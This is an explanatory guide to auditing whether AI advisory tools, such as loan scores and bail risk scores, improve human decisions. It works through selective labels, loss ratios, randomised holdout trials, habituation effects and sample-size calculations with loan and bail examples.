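# Auditing how AI advisory tools affect the quality of decisions in organisations

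## What an audit of decision quality has to establish

An AI advisory tool gives a score, recommendation or analysis to a person who makes the final decision. Banks use these tools in lending, employers in hiring, courts in setting bail, and managers in decisions about investments and strategy. An audit of decision quality has to establish whether these people decide better with the advice than without it. Decision quality means how good a choice was given the information, options and aims at the time, regardless of how it turned out.

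Figures on AI adoption and profit do not show whether AI improves decisions. In *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, Lichtenberg (2026) reported for Fortune that 25.0% of US establishments use AI, a figure Goldman Sachs economists took from a Census Bureau survey. The Bureau asks about use "in any business function", so a shop that drafts its advertisements with a chatbot counts the same as a bank that uses AI to score every applicant. In *The state of AI in 2026*, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,719 people in many industries for the consultancy McKinsey, and 37% attributed at least some effect on their organisation's operating profit to AI. But profit also depends on prices, wages and interest rates, and an AI tool can raise it without changing any decisions, for example by letting a bank make the same ones with fewer staff.

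In McKinsey's survey, half of the respondents who use AI in their own work said it helps them make better decisions, but they were judging their own decisions. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) argues that evaluators need to look at objective performance and how well people recover from errors, as well as confidence and trust.

### One loan, from score to repayment

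Suppose a person applies to a bank for a $10,000 loan. The tool produces a score from the application and the credit record. The FDIC, the US deposit insurer, explains in *Scoring and Modeling* (March 2007), a chapter in a manual for bank examiners, that the widely used FICO scores rank people by how likely they are to fall seriously behind on payments within 24 months. A bank picks a cut-off score and refuses credit below it. Some banks also set a band of scores in which an officer reviews the case. This applicant's score falls in the band, and the tool recommends declining. The officer reads the file, learns that the applicant has just moved to a better-paid job, and approves the loan. Over the next two years, the applicant repays or defaults.

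An audit of accuracy compares scores with repayments. Examiners can check that delinquency rises as the scores get worse, and the bank should back-test the model by comparing its forecasts with outcomes from a period that the developers did not use. These checks cover the tool's output but not the officer's decision, so the tool could pass all of them while lending stayed the same or got worse. The officers may already have been spotting the same warning signs, or they may accept the score on easy applications and dismiss it on hard ones, where it would have helped. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) similarly point out that accurate recommendations may not improve judges' bail decisions if the judges selectively ignore them. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) proposes that auditors quantify the risk in the joint behaviour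 of people and AI.

### Three systems to compare

Ben-Michael and colleagues distinguish three ways of reaching a decision. With the human alone, the officer sees only the file. With human and AI together, the officer sees the file and the score. With the AI alone, the bank applies the cut-off without an officer intervening. To find out whether the advice is worth giving, the bank has to compare officers who see the score with officers who do not. It also has to compare officers' decisions with those of the AI alone if it wants to know whether the officers add anything to the tool. An accuracy audit evaluates only the AI alone, and the bank may never intend to use it that way.

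*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) explains that the evidence on people differs in kind from the evidence on tools. Officers' decisions take effect, so they produce repayment records. But once an officer has seen the score on an application, no one can observe what she would have decided without it, and she may have relied on impressions she never wrote down. An analyst can rerun the tool on any past application and knows exactly which inputs it used, but can observe the result of its recommendation only where the officer made the same decision.

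A counterfactual is what would have happened to the same case under another decision or without the advice. Each loan has two counterfactuals. One is what the officer would have done without the score, and the other is how the applicant would have behaved if the bank had decided the other way. Auditors cannot observe either for a single loan, but they can estimate averages over many loans. The most credible estimates use a holdout, which is a randomly chosen set of cases or deciders that does not get the advice.

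### Right and wrong decisions

To judge whether a decision was right, an auditor needs a ground truth, the fact to compare it with. For a loan decision, that fact is whether the applicant would repay if the bank lent. Bank records contain a proxy for this. Lenders often class an account as bad once it is 90 days overdue, but the FDIC notes that definitions differ between banks. A borrower who falls three months behind and then repays in full may therefore count as a failure at one bank but not at another. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) distinguishes such proxies from the outcome the decision-maker cares about.

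A harder problem is that the bank sees repayment only on the loans it makes. This is the problem of selective labels, in which the decision determines which outcomes anyone sees. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that it recurs wherever earlier decisions screen people in or out. D'Amour encountered it as a graduate student consulting for a company that made very small loans. The company could check the model's predicted defaults on loans that officers had approved and the model would have refused, because it had repayment data for them. It had no such data for applicants the officers had refused, so it could not check whether those the model would have approved would have repaid.

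Model developers commonly fill this gap by reject inference, in which they assume how refused applicants would have performed and add those assumed results to the data. According to the FDIC, they do this because lending to likely defaulters just to improve a model would cost too much. The method is weak for an audit because any conclusion about whether the refusals were right depends on the assumed results.

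A decision can be wrong in two ways. A false positive is a restrictive decision in a case that would have gone well without it, and a false negative is a permissive decision in a case that goes badly. "Positive" here means restrictive because the terms come from tests for a danger, where a positive result means the test detected it.

| | Applicant would repay | Applicant would default |
|---|---|---|
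| Officer declines | False positive; the bank never finds out | Correct refusal; the bank never finds out |
| Officer approves | Correct approval; the bank sees repayment | False negative; the bank sees the default |

The two errors seldom cost the same. The loss ratio is the cost of a false positive divided by the cost of a false negative. If the bank forgoes $1,000 in profit when it refuses a good borrower and loses $5,000 on a default, its loss ratio is 0.2. Suppose the advice leads officers to refuse 25 more people in every thousand applications, 20 who would have repaid and 5 who would have defaulted. The bank forgoes $20,000 in profit and avoids $25,000 in losses, so the advice helps a little. If the loss ratio were 0.5, with the same loss on each default, the bank would forgo $50,000 to avoid that $25,000, and the advice would do harm. The advice breaks even at a loss ratio of 0.25.

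D'Amour observes that a default mostly hurts the lender and a mistaken refusal mostly hurts the applicant. A ratio taken from the bank's accounts alone therefore leaves out most of the harm from false positives. No statistical method can supply the right ratio, so management has to choose it, preferably before anyone has seen the results, and the auditor should report how much the verdict depends on it. Ben-Michael and colleagues also acknowledge that the measure assesses each decision only by what would happen after a lenient decision, although the right choice may also depend on what would happen after a severe one.

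### Overrides and over-reliance

An override is a human decision that departs from the tool's recommendation. The Open Risk Manual, an online reference work, separates high-side overrides, in which the officer refuses an applicant the system would accept, from low-side overrides, in which the officer accepts an applicant the system would refuse. The officer in the example made a low-side override. The FDIC expects managers to review how overrides perform, but selective labels limit the repayment evidence to low-side overrides, because an applicant refused in a high-side override gets no loan to repay. Any default rate a bank quotes for its overrides therefore covers only the low-side ones.

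Over-reliance, also called automation bias, means following wrong advice when one's own judgement would have been right. Suppose a loan officer would, on her own, have approved an applicant who would have repaid, but she declines because the tool recommends it. The file doesn't show the mistake, since the officer and the tool agree and there is no loan whose repayment could prove them wrong. An auditor can therefore learn very little from a high rate of agreement, because officers agree with a tool both when it is right and when they have stopped checking it.

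### Why a good outcome does not prove a good decision

A bank that lends at a 5% risk of default, and charges enough interest to cover that risk, should expect one such loan in twenty to fail. The failed loan was no worse a decision than the other nineteen. An officer who lends to a friend with hopeless finances has decided badly, even if the friend later inherits enough to repay the loan.

Even people who agree that outcomes should not count when judging a decision find it hard to ignore them. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, ran five experiments in which students were given all the relevant information the decision-maker had, plus the result. In the first, 20 undergraduates rated medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician chose a bypass operation for a 55-year-old man. The operation would relieve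 his pain and lengthen his life, but 8% of patients die from it. The average rating was 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. Across all the matched pairs, students rated the successful version higher 44% of the time, the failed version higher 9% of the time, and both the same otherwise. Seven of the eight students asked afterwards said that outcomes should not count, but those seven had also shown the bias.

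The later experiments tested other explanations. A second group, of 41 people, also rated the arguments for and against each choice. Good results made the favourable arguments seem stronger in only some of the cases, so shifts of attention explain at most part of the bias. The third experiment used gambles on a fair roulette wheel, where nobody could have hidden knowledge of the outcome. On a scale from −30 to 30, ratings of a risky choice were about 10 points higher when it paid off, and ratings of a safe choice were 5 points higher when the rejected gamble would have lost. In the fourth, Baron and Hershey excluded the ratings of anyone who thought outcomes relevant. A smaller bias remained, even in forecasts of the physician's future competence.

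The fifth experiment gave each of 111 students only one version of a story, so that nobody could compare the winning and losing versions. In the story, another student bet twice on drawing a red card, first from a deck of unknown make-up and then from an ordinary one. Among the 29 who read that both bets won, 13 became more willing to let that student choose for them and one became less willing. Among the 29 who read that both bets lost, three became more willing and 12 less. Yet the loser had better reason to switch decks, because drawing a black card first suggested that the unknown deck held more black cards than red. The winner had drawn a red card first, which was a reason to stay with that deck.

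These experiments used small groups of students judging invented cases. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the first experiment with 692 people, under a plan registered in advance, and again found that outcomes affected the ratings. How strong the bias is among professional auditors is still unknown, but whoever reviews a loan file should not know whether the borrower defaulted, since this precaution takes little effort.

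Baron and Hershey accept two uses of outcomes in judging decisions. A bad outcome is some evidence of a bad decision when the reviewer does not know what the decision-maker knew. Over a series of similar decisions, outcomes show whether people estimated the probabilities correctly.

### Who can audit, and what access they need

The FDIC accepts an auditor with technical skills, a consultant or an internal party as the reviewer of a scoring model, provided the reviewer is as independent as practicable. The same people could audit decisions, but their access, skills and independence differ. A bank's model validation team, which tests models that others built, has the tool and its data but usually lacks the officers' decisions. Internal audit can demand records from any department but may need help with the statistics. An outside assessor is the most independent but starts without the tool or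 any records, so the contract has to secure access to individual cases.

All of them need the same record for each case: what the tool recommended, whether the officer saw it, what she decided and when, and any later outcome. The record has to include recommendations that officers did not see, which the organisation can capture by running the tool in the background (silent logging). Vendors sometimes refuse to share formulas or code and provide third-party validation reports instead. This makes it harder to check the model's design, but the comparison that Ben-Michael and colleagues propose needs the tool's recommendations, not its code. A validation report from the vendor also cannot show how this bank's officers use the score.

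An auditor with access to records still cannot decide who sees the advice unless management grants that power. Without it, the auditor has to work from existing differences in who saw the advice.

### Sorting decisions by frequency and delay

The methods that can work depend mostly on how often a decision recurs and how soon its outcome is known. The frequencies below are rough and vary between organisations.

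| Decision | How often | When the outcome arrives | What an auditor can use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer loan | Many a day | Up to two years, approved loans only | Holdout; early arrears in place of final default |
| Bail | Several a day in a busy court | Weeks to months, mainly for those released | Holdout; existing court records |
| Hire | Dozens to hundreds a year | A year or more, people hired only | Records pooled over years; short experiments |
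| Purchase of listed shares | Dozens a year | Months to years, visible even for shares not bought | Forecasts recorded in advance and scored later |
| Acquisition of a company | Once in several years | Years, and open to dispute | Direct tests of the advice; a record of reasons and forecasts |

A bank that decides 200 applications a day decides 50,000 in a working year. Luck largely averages out over that many decisions, so auditors can detect a modest effect of the advice. The delay in outcomes is the greater obstacle, because a tool may have changed twice before the first loans reach 24 months. Auditors can then use a surrogate outcome (an early measurement that predicts a later one), such as a missed payment in the first six months. Share purchases have slow and noisy results, but selective labels are largely not a problem for them, because the shares that a fund turned down still have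 market prices.

An auditor cannot tell whether a single acquisition was a good decision by waiting to see how it turns out. If a purchase had a 60% chance of success when the directors approved it, it had a 40% chance of failing however well they reasoned, and nobody can observe what would have happened if the company had not bought. The auditor can still examine the advice, including whether the tool would have argued as readily for the opposite course, and what the directors expected before they heard it, if anyone wrote that down.

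## Measuring the effect of advice when the other outcome is never seen

A bank can find out whether advice leads its officers to make more or fewer false positives, even though selective labels prevent it from counting them. Ben-Michael and colleagues proved that showing the advice on a random selection of cases is enough, provided the advice affects repayment only through the officer's decision. An auditor can then compute the difference in error rates between decisions made with and without the advice, but not either error rate itself.

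### The derivation, with a loan example

Suppose a bank randomly assigns 2,000 applications to two arms of 1,000. In one arm the officers see only the file, and in the other they also see the tool's recommendation.

| Per 1,000 applications | Without advice | With advice | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 600 | 640 | +40 |
| Approved and defaulted (bad approvals) | 60 | 70 | +10 |
| Approved and repaid (good approvals) | 540 | 570 | +30 |
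| Refused, would have repaid (wrongful refusals) | Unknown | Unknown | −30 |

The bank can count everything in the table except the wrongful refusals, yet it can work out how they changed. Every applicant who would repay ends up either as a good approval or as a wrongful refusal. Because the bank assigned applications at random, the share of applicants who would repay is the same in both arms, apart from chance. If officers with the advice approve 30 more of these people, they must wrongly refuse 30 fewer. The formula follows:

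**Change in total error = change in bad approvals − loss ratio × change in good approvals**

Both changes are shares of all applications, including the refused ones. Total error means false negatives plus the loss ratio times false positives, so its unit is one false negative. (One line of the published derivation has a sign the wrong way round. The theorem that follows it is correct, and so is the same line in the 2024 preprint by Ben-Michael and colleagues.)

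In the example, bad approvals rise by 1 percentage point and good approvals by 3. At a loss ratio of 1, total error falls by 2 points, so the advice helps. At a ratio of 0.1, total error rises by 0.7 points, so the advice does harm. At a ratio of one third, total error does not change.

The next table shows why an auditor can calculate the difference in error but not the level of error. It gives three possible numbers of applicants who would repay, all consistent with the bank's records.

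| Would repay, per 1,000 | Wrongful refusals without advice | Wrongful refusals with advice | All errors without advice | All errors with advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 60 | 30 | 120 | 100 |
| 750 | 210 | 180 | 270 | 250 |
| 900 | 360 | 330 | 420 | 400 |

Without advice, the officers may be wrong 12% or 42% of the time, but the advice removes 20 errors per thousand in every row. An auditor still cannot answer some natural questions, such as whether a typical refusal is more likely to be correct with the advice. If 600 applicants would repay, the share of refusals that are mistaken falls from 15% to 8% with the advice, but if 900 would repay, it rises from 90% to 92%.

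The default rate among approved loans, which banks usually watch, would be misleading here. It rises from 10% to 10.9%, which looks like harm, but the rate doesn't reflect the 30 additional creditworthy people who got a loan. A tool that made officers refuse all but the safest applicants would improve the default rate, however many good borrowers they turned away. Ben-Michael and colleagues make a related point about ordinary A/B tests, which measure effects on decisions and on outcomes separately. Such a test would show approvals up by 4 points and defaults up by 1, but not whether the decisions had improved.

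The auditor scores each application as 1 if the officer approved it and the borrower defaulted, minus the loss ratio if the officer approved it and the borrower repaid, and 0 if the officer refused it. The difference between the two arms' average scores is the change in total error. At a loss ratio of 1, the averages are −0.48 without advice and −0.50 with it. Ben-Michael and colleagues also provide an estimator that adjusts for applicants' recorded characteristics, and their free R package, aihuman, does the analysis. With only 1,000 applications per arm, the margin of error would be more than 5 points either way, so a real bank would need many more applications to detect a 2-point change.

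The method makes no assumption about how officers reach their decisions, so the subtraction still holds if they rely on an applicant's manner in an interview or on an unrecorded telephone call. This is its main advantage over methods that predict how refused applicants would have behaved.

### Choosing the loss ratio

At the earlier bank's loss ratio of 0.2 ($1,000 of forgone profit against a $5,000 default), the 10 extra defaults cost $50,000 and the 30 extra good loans earn $30,000, so the advice costs the bank $20 per application. If management also counts $1,500 of harm to each creditworthy applicant it turns away, the loss ratio rises to 0.5 and the advice produces a net benefit of $25 per application.

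The same data therefore support opposite verdicts, depending on the ratio used. Managers who cannot agree on one ratio may still agree on a range. If that range is 0.5 to 2, it excludes the break-even point of one third, so every ratio in it gives the same verdict.

Sampling error makes the break-even point uncertain. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore run two tests at each of many candidate ratios. One tests whether the data rule out that officers do at least as well without the advice, and the other tests whether the data rule out that they do at least as well with it. The results divide the ratios into those that favour the advice, those that favour doing without it, and an ambiguous range in between. With 1,000 applications per arm, every ratio in the loan example is ambiguous. With 20,000 per arm and the same proportions, the results would favour doing without the advice at ratios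 below about 0.18 and favour the advice above about 0.57. An auditor can show a board these results without first persuading its members to accept a particular ratio.

A single ratio also assumes that all errors of one kind cost the same, which is false if some applicants want $500 and others $50,000. The auditor can let the costs depend on the amount requested, because the bank knows that amount before it assigns the application to an arm. Correct decisions can also involve losses. For example, detaining someone who would have reoffended costs money and takes away that person's liberty. The preprint extends the formula to include such losses, which is possible because the same subtraction gives the change in correct refusals. In the loan example, 10 more bad approvals mean 10 fewer correct refusals.

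### Bounds for the tool alone

The bank may also want to know whether to drop the officers and apply the tool's recommendations directly. The experiment has no arm in which the tool decides, but silent logging records the tool's recommendation for every application. Suppose the tool would approve 620 of the 1,000 applicants in each arm.

| The tool's 620 approvals | Officers without advice | Officers with advice |
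|---|---|---|
| Officer also approved, borrower defaulted | 45 | 50 |
| Officer also approved, borrower repaid | 515 | 550 |
| Officer refused, outcome unseen | 60 | 20 |

Random assignment means that the 620 are the same mix of people in both arms, apart from chance, so the auditor can use the arm with fewer unseen outcomes. Here that is the arm with advice, where 20 outcomes are unseen. The tool alone makes 50 bad approvals and 570 good ones if all 20 would have repaid, or 70 bad and 550 good if all 20 would have defaulted.

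The auditor can put both extremes into the formula. At a loss ratio of 1, the tool's total error is 0 to 4 points lower than that of officers without advice, so the tool alone is at least as good as they are, even though 20 outcomes are missing. The tool is between 2 points better and 2 points worse than officers who see the advice, so the auditor cannot rank the two from this experiment. If the bank had only the arm without advice, the tool could be anywhere from 5 points better to 7 points worse than the unaided officers.

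The width of these bounds is the share of unseen outcomes multiplied by one plus the loss ratio, since each unseen applicant could have been a good or a bad approval. The bounds therefore narrow when officers approve most of the applicants whom the tool would approve. Approving someone the tool would refuse does not widen the bounds, because the bank sees the outcome. In the bail trial that Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed, judges who saw the advice disagreed with it in about a quarter of cases, but they imposed cash bail against a recommendation to release in only 7.4%.

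An auditor can compute such bounds for any rule that makes recommendations from the recorded data, including one the bank has never used. Ben-Michael and colleagues did this for Llama 3, a large language model, by giving it the same facts about each arrestee that the risk score used. A bank could compare a vendor's new version with its own officers in the same way before installing it. The method works poorly for a tool much more lenient than the officers, because most of the additional people it would approve have no repayment record.

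Estimating a single figure instead of a range requires further assumptions. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) sets out two that suffice. The first is that among applicants with the same recorded data, those whom officers refused would have repaid as often as those they approved. The second is that applicants of every kind have some chance of approval. The first is hard to accept in lending because it implies that officers learn nothing useful beyond the recorded data, and lenders often employ officers to learn more than that data shows.

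### Where the assumptions can fail

The advice must not reach the applicant. If an officer tells a borrower that the computer rated her a poor risk, she may take more care to repay, or she may give up. Either way, the advice has directly changed her behaviour, and the two arms no longer contain the same share of people who would repay. How serious this problem is depends on the setting. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in Utah where judges made the first decision about release from files alone, so defendants could not know what the judge had seen. A loan officer who talks to applicants can easily reveal the advice.

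Advice on one case must also not affect decisions on others. An officer who sees scores on half of her applications may learn what the tool looks for and apply it to the rest. The two arms then become more alike, and the comparison understates the effect of the advice. Ben-Michael and colleagues used only first arrests, so a score shown in someone's earlier case could not influence a later one, but a judge could still learn general lessons from the scores. A fixed lending budget can also link cases, because an approval in one arm may force a refusal in the other.

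The formula treats each decision as a yes or a no, but few real decisions are that simple. The analysis of the bail trial merged small and large cash bail and left out other conditions, such as monitoring and drug testing. Even then, the decision did not determine who went free, since some people paid the bail and others stayed in jail on a hold from another authority. In lending, an officer who sees a poor score may approve the loan at a higher interest rate. Some borrowers who would have repaid at the ordinary rate may default at the higher one, so "would repay if approved" no longer means the same thing in both arms. An auditor should therefore check whether the advice changed the terms of approved loans before using the formula, because the yes-or-no comparison is unreliable if it did.

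Finally, the formula ignores what would happen after the severe decision. For a bank this is often acceptable, because a refusal ends its involvement. This is harder to defend in bail decisions, where detention can cause someone to lose a job and may make a later offence more likely.

### Judging a decision on both outcomes

Imai and colleagues sort defendants into four types according to what would happen after each decision.

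| Type | Rearrested if released? | Rearrested after cash bail? | Correct decision under the formula above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | No | No | Release |
| Backlash | No | Yes | Release |
| Preventable | Yes | No | Cash bail |
| Hopeless | Yes | Yes | Cash bail |

An ordinary risk score predicts only what would happen after release, so it cannot separate preventable cases from hopeless ones. The formula above counts cash bail as correct in both, although it does not prevent a rearrest in a hopeless case. A triage score would estimate how likely a defendant is to belong to each type, and the people running the system would set a value for each decision in each type. Imai and colleagues develop the method for evaluating decisions this way but do not build a score for courts.

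No one can observe a defendant's type, because each person receives only one decision. Koch and Imai (2025), in *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*, work out what an evaluator can determine without it. Suppose half of the patients who receive a treatment survive, and so do half of those who do not. The treatment may make no difference to anyone, or it may save half of the patients and kill the other half. Both cases produce the same survival rates, so an evaluator cannot use those rates to tell them apart. The evaluator would need to do so to follow the principle "first, do no harm", which counts killing a patient as worse than failing to save one.

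Koch and Imai prove that an evaluator can compare any two decision rules only if the loss is additive, meaning that the part of the loss that depends on the decision is a sum of terms, each involving the outcome under just one possible decision. Suppose a judge can release, supervise or detain. An evaluator can add a penalty for detaining someone for whom supervision would have been enough, because that penalty depends only on what would have happened under supervision. A special penalty for releasing someone who would offend if released but not if supervised involves two outcomes for the same person, so the evaluator cannot estimate the resulting loss from the data alone. The penalty becomes usable if the evaluator assumes there are no backlash cases, in which a stricter decision causes a crime.

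With only two options, an additive loss of this kind always ranks decision rules in the same order as some ordinary loss based on what happened. The additive loss therefore matters most when there are three or more options, as when a bank can lend the full amount, lend less or refuse. No ordinary loss can then account for regret over a decision that was harsher than necessary.

To put a value on each system separately, Imai and colleagues need a stronger assumption about the human decisions. Among cases with the same recorded information, the judge's choice must be unrelated to how the defendant would behave, and every available decision must have some chance of occurring in every kind of case. Randomising the advice guarantees neither condition. The first is plausible in Utah because the researchers obtained the material that the judges read, including the arresting officers' written statements,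 and used a language model to turn the text into variables for the analysis. Few banks could obtain a comparable record of what their officers learn when they interview applicants, and a bank that always refuses people with a recent bankruptcy fails the second condition for that group.

One exception is a yes-or-no decision where the auditor wants only the difference between people with the advice and people without it. Randomising the advice is again enough in that case, even when both outcomes count. But the auditor needs to know what happened after severe decisions as well as lenient ones. Courts can look up rearrests among people given cash bail. A bank would have to follow up the applicants it refused, for example to see whether they borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate.

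Counting both outcomes also means that management has to set more values. With four possible decisions and two outcomes, an unrestricted version requires 64. For the choice between release and cash bail, Imai and colleagues used only three: the loss from cash bail itself, the loss from a crime that follows it, and the regret over unnecessary bail. Whether judges did better with the advice still depended on the values chosen. For a yes-or-no lending decision, one loss ratio and the simpler formula are a better starting point.

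## Running a holdout inside a working organisation

The people in a holdout talk to each other, learn from the tool and can get advice elsewhere. The auditor therefore has to settle several design questions before the trial starts, beginning with what to randomise.

### Cases, people, teams or periods

Randomising cases is the cheapest option. As each application arrives, a computer decides whether the officer will see the tool's recommendation. Every officer handles some applications with the recommendation and some without it, so strict and lenient officers are spread evenly across the two arms. Officers should not be able to predict the assignment. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) describes a bail trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, analysed by Ben-Michael and colleagues, in which the judge saw the risk score only when the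 case number was even. A loan officer who knew of such a rule could pass odd-numbered applications to a colleague.

A bank can instead randomise officers, so that some see the advice on all their applications and others on none. This stops an officer from applying what she learns on advised applications to unadvised ones. Alibaba ran a trial of this kind with 647 customer service workers, assigned by employee ID to work with or without an AI agent, according to *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026).

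Officers who sit together may still share what they learn. *Randomization Strategies and Contamination in Higher Education Interventions* describes a chatbot trial in a large college course. No student crossed from one group to the other, but students with the chatbot reported sharing its messages with classmates. Randomising whole branches would keep most sharing between officers within one group, but a bank with 30 branches would have only 30 units to compare.

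A small office can randomise by week, so that everyone sees the advice in some weeks and no one sees it in others. But officers carry lessons from one week into the next, and a year has only 52 weeks to compare.

### What to log and what to fix in advance

The tool should still run in the background on every application in the holdout. The log should record the tool's recommendation, version and inputs.

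With silent logging, an auditor can estimate how much the advice improves the decisions it changes, using a calculation from *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026). Suppose officers agree with the hidden recommendation in 80% of holdout cases and with the visible one in 90% of other cases, and total error is 3 percentage points lower with the advice. If seeing the advice never leads an officer to reject a recommendation she would have matched on her own, the advice changed 10% of decisions and avoided three errors for every ten decisions it changed.

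Before the trial starts, the bank should write down the outcome (such as 90 days overdue within 24 months), the loss ratio or range of ratios, the method of analysis and the date or number of cases at which the trial will end. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends registering such a plan publicly and reporting every departure from it. A bank that wants to keep its plan private can give internal audit a dated copy.

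The stopping rule matters because results fluctuate. A manager who tests the results at five evenly spaced points and stops the first time they pass the usual 5% threshold has about a 14% chance of finding an effect when there is none. If the bank wants to look early, for example to stop a harmful tool, it should set a stricter threshold for each early look.

### Advice by another route

An officer in the holdout can paste an application into a public chatbot. In an online experiment, *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) estimated that 13% of the comparison group used outside AI. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, interviewed 16 experts who had run or were running trials of AI assistance. The experts' suggestions included blocking websites, monitoring use, keeping the groups on separate schedules, and offering an amnesty after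 the trial so that people could admit to breaking the rules.

The bank also has to decide whether officers in the holdout may use a public chatbot. If officers already use one and would go on doing so, allowing it lets the bank measure what its own tool adds to current practice, while forbidding it lets the bank measure the effect of AI advice compared with none.

Some officers who have the advice will ignore it. In another Alibaba trial, *Generative AI in Action* (2026) found that 17.9% of the service agents with access to an AI assistant never used it, while 6.2% used it in every chat. The main analysis should still compare everyone by assigned group, because people who choose to use a tool may differ from those who do not.

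A holdout can also give misleading results if people avoid working without AI. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, paid 57 software developers to work on tasks they chose themselves, and randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task. In a survey, 30% to 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR concluded that its results probably understated how much time AI saved. A bank can avoid much of this problem by automatically assigning each application to be handled with or without AI as it arrives, and counting every application, including any that officers leave unfinished.

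### When people change with exposure

If the bank plans to show the advice on every application, it needs to know how officers decide once they are used to seeing it. In a trial that randomises cases, an officer sees the advice on only some of them, so she may never come to trust it, or tire of it, as much as she would if she always saw it.

Suppose the tool is right 80% of the time, and officers who see its advice on every application eventually follow it 20 percentage points more often than they did at first, whether or not it is right. Following the tool instead of contradicting it raises the chance of a correct decision from 20% to 80%, so this change adds 12 percentage points to the share of correct decisions. If the change is proportional to exposure, officers who see the advice on half their applications gain only 6 points, and the trial understates the benefit of full exposure by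 6 points.

A trial that randomises cases can also overstate a tool's effect on decisions. Raji and Liu model judges who respond less as warnings pile up. These judges see fewer warnings in the trial than they would in full use, so they respond more strongly to each one. Raji and Liu also reassigned the Dane County cases to simulated judges, and found that changing which judges saw the scores altered the estimated effect by up to ten times for one group of defendants. The simulation assumed that exposure to the tool changes how judges respond, so it shows how large the error could be but not whether it occurred in Dane County.

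*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) tested for carry-over between cases in the Dane County trial. It found no significant evidence that the judge's decisions depended on how many cases at the previous hearing date had come with a score. Raji and Liu object that the judge saw scores on about half the cases throughout. The judge's trust could have settled at the level that half exposure produces, and a test based on the order of cases could not detect that.

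Wang and Baiocchi define four effects that separate first reactions from later habits. The table gives an invented example for the third month of a trial. Positive numbers mean fewer errors.

| Effect | Comparison in month 3 | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Global | Officers who have always had the advice, against officers who never had it | −1 |
| Immediate | Officers who first get the advice in month 3, against officers who never had it | +3 |
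| Habituation | Officers who have always had the advice, against officers who first get it in month 3 | −4 |
| Skilling | Officers who lose the advice in month 3, against officers who never had it | −2 |

The global effect always equals the immediate effect plus the habituation effect, because the results of the officers who first get the advice in month 3 appear in both comparisons and cancel out. Here, +3 and −4 give −1. A pilot that measured only the immediate effect would have made the tool look beneficial, even though it does harm in regular use.

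The bank can also use the separate effects to decide what to fix. When a benefit fades, officers may have stopped checking the advice or started ignoring it, and Wang and Baiocchi recommend interviews to find out which. Refresher training may help, and so may showing the advice only on cases where officers tend to benefit from it. When early harm turns into a benefit, officers can practise on past cases before using the tool on real ones. The negative skilling effect in the table means that officers who lose the advice now decide worse than if they had never had it, so any outage of the tool would be a problem for the bank.

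Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 trials of algorithmic advice published between January 2023 and June 2026. Every trial included people who saw the advice more than once, but only 51 dealt with effects that change with exposure. The reviewers used an AI tool to search for papers, screen them and extract data, and one of the two checked and corrected the extracted data.

### The stepped double wedge design

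Wang and Baiocchi propose estimating all four effects with a stepped double wedge design, in which some officers start receiving the advice at staggered times and others stop. A three-month version has six groups.

| Group of officers | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | Advice | Advice | Advice |
| Never | None | None | None |
| Start in month 2 | None | Advice | Advice |
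| Start in month 3 | None | None | Advice |
| Stop in month 2 | Advice | None | None |
| Stop in month 3 | Advice | Advice | None |

In month 3, the auditor estimates the global effect by comparing the "always" and "never" groups, and the skilling effect by comparing "stop in month 3" with "never". Each comparison is between officers working in the same month, so a change in the economy does not distort it. But because the steps are monthly, whatever officers learn in their first month counts as part of the immediate effect.

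The design makes estimates less precise. If the six groups are the same size, all the officers contribute to the estimate of the global effect in month 1, but only a third of them do in month 3. Wang and Baiocchi calculate group sizes that reduce this loss of precision by making the "always" and "never" groups larger than the others.

They also used simulations to find how many deciders a trial needs before the double wedge estimates the global effect more accurately than randomising cases alone. It needed more than about 175 when full exposure raised agreement with the tool by 20 points, and about 3,700 when full exposure raised it by 5 points. Few banks have that many loan officers. A bank with a few dozen will usually do better to randomise cases and watch the log for signs of change, such as officers agreeing more and more often with recommendations they cannot see. A bank with more officers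 can assign each one to have the advice always or never. This measures the global effect more precisely than the double wedge, but it does not measure the other three effects.

### How many decisions a trial needs

In the loan example with 1,000 applications per arm, the advice reduced total error by 2 points at a loss ratio of 1. The applications' scores (1, −1 or 0) have a variance of 0.37 without advice and 0.39 with it. The standard error of the difference is therefore the square root of (0.37 + 0.39) ÷ 1,000, or about 2.8 points, which is larger than the effect.

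Auditors commonly aim for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists, at the 5% significance level. The number of cases needed is then:

**Cases per arm = 7.85 × (sum of the two variances) ÷ (effect)²**

The 7.85 is the square of 1.96 + 0.84, the values from the normal distribution for a 5% significance level and 80% power. With an effect of 0.02, the formula gives about 14,900 cases per arm. A bank that decides 200 applications a day would need seven months to fill both arms, and then up to two years to see who repays.

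Several things push the number up:

- **Leakage.** If 13% of the holdout gets equivalent advice elsewhere and 17% of the other arm ignores the tool, a 2-point effect shrinks to about 1.4 points. The trial then needs about 30,400 cases per arm.
- **Comparing groups of applicants.** Testing whether the advice helps one group more than another takes about four times as many cases as testing the overall effect, according to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*.
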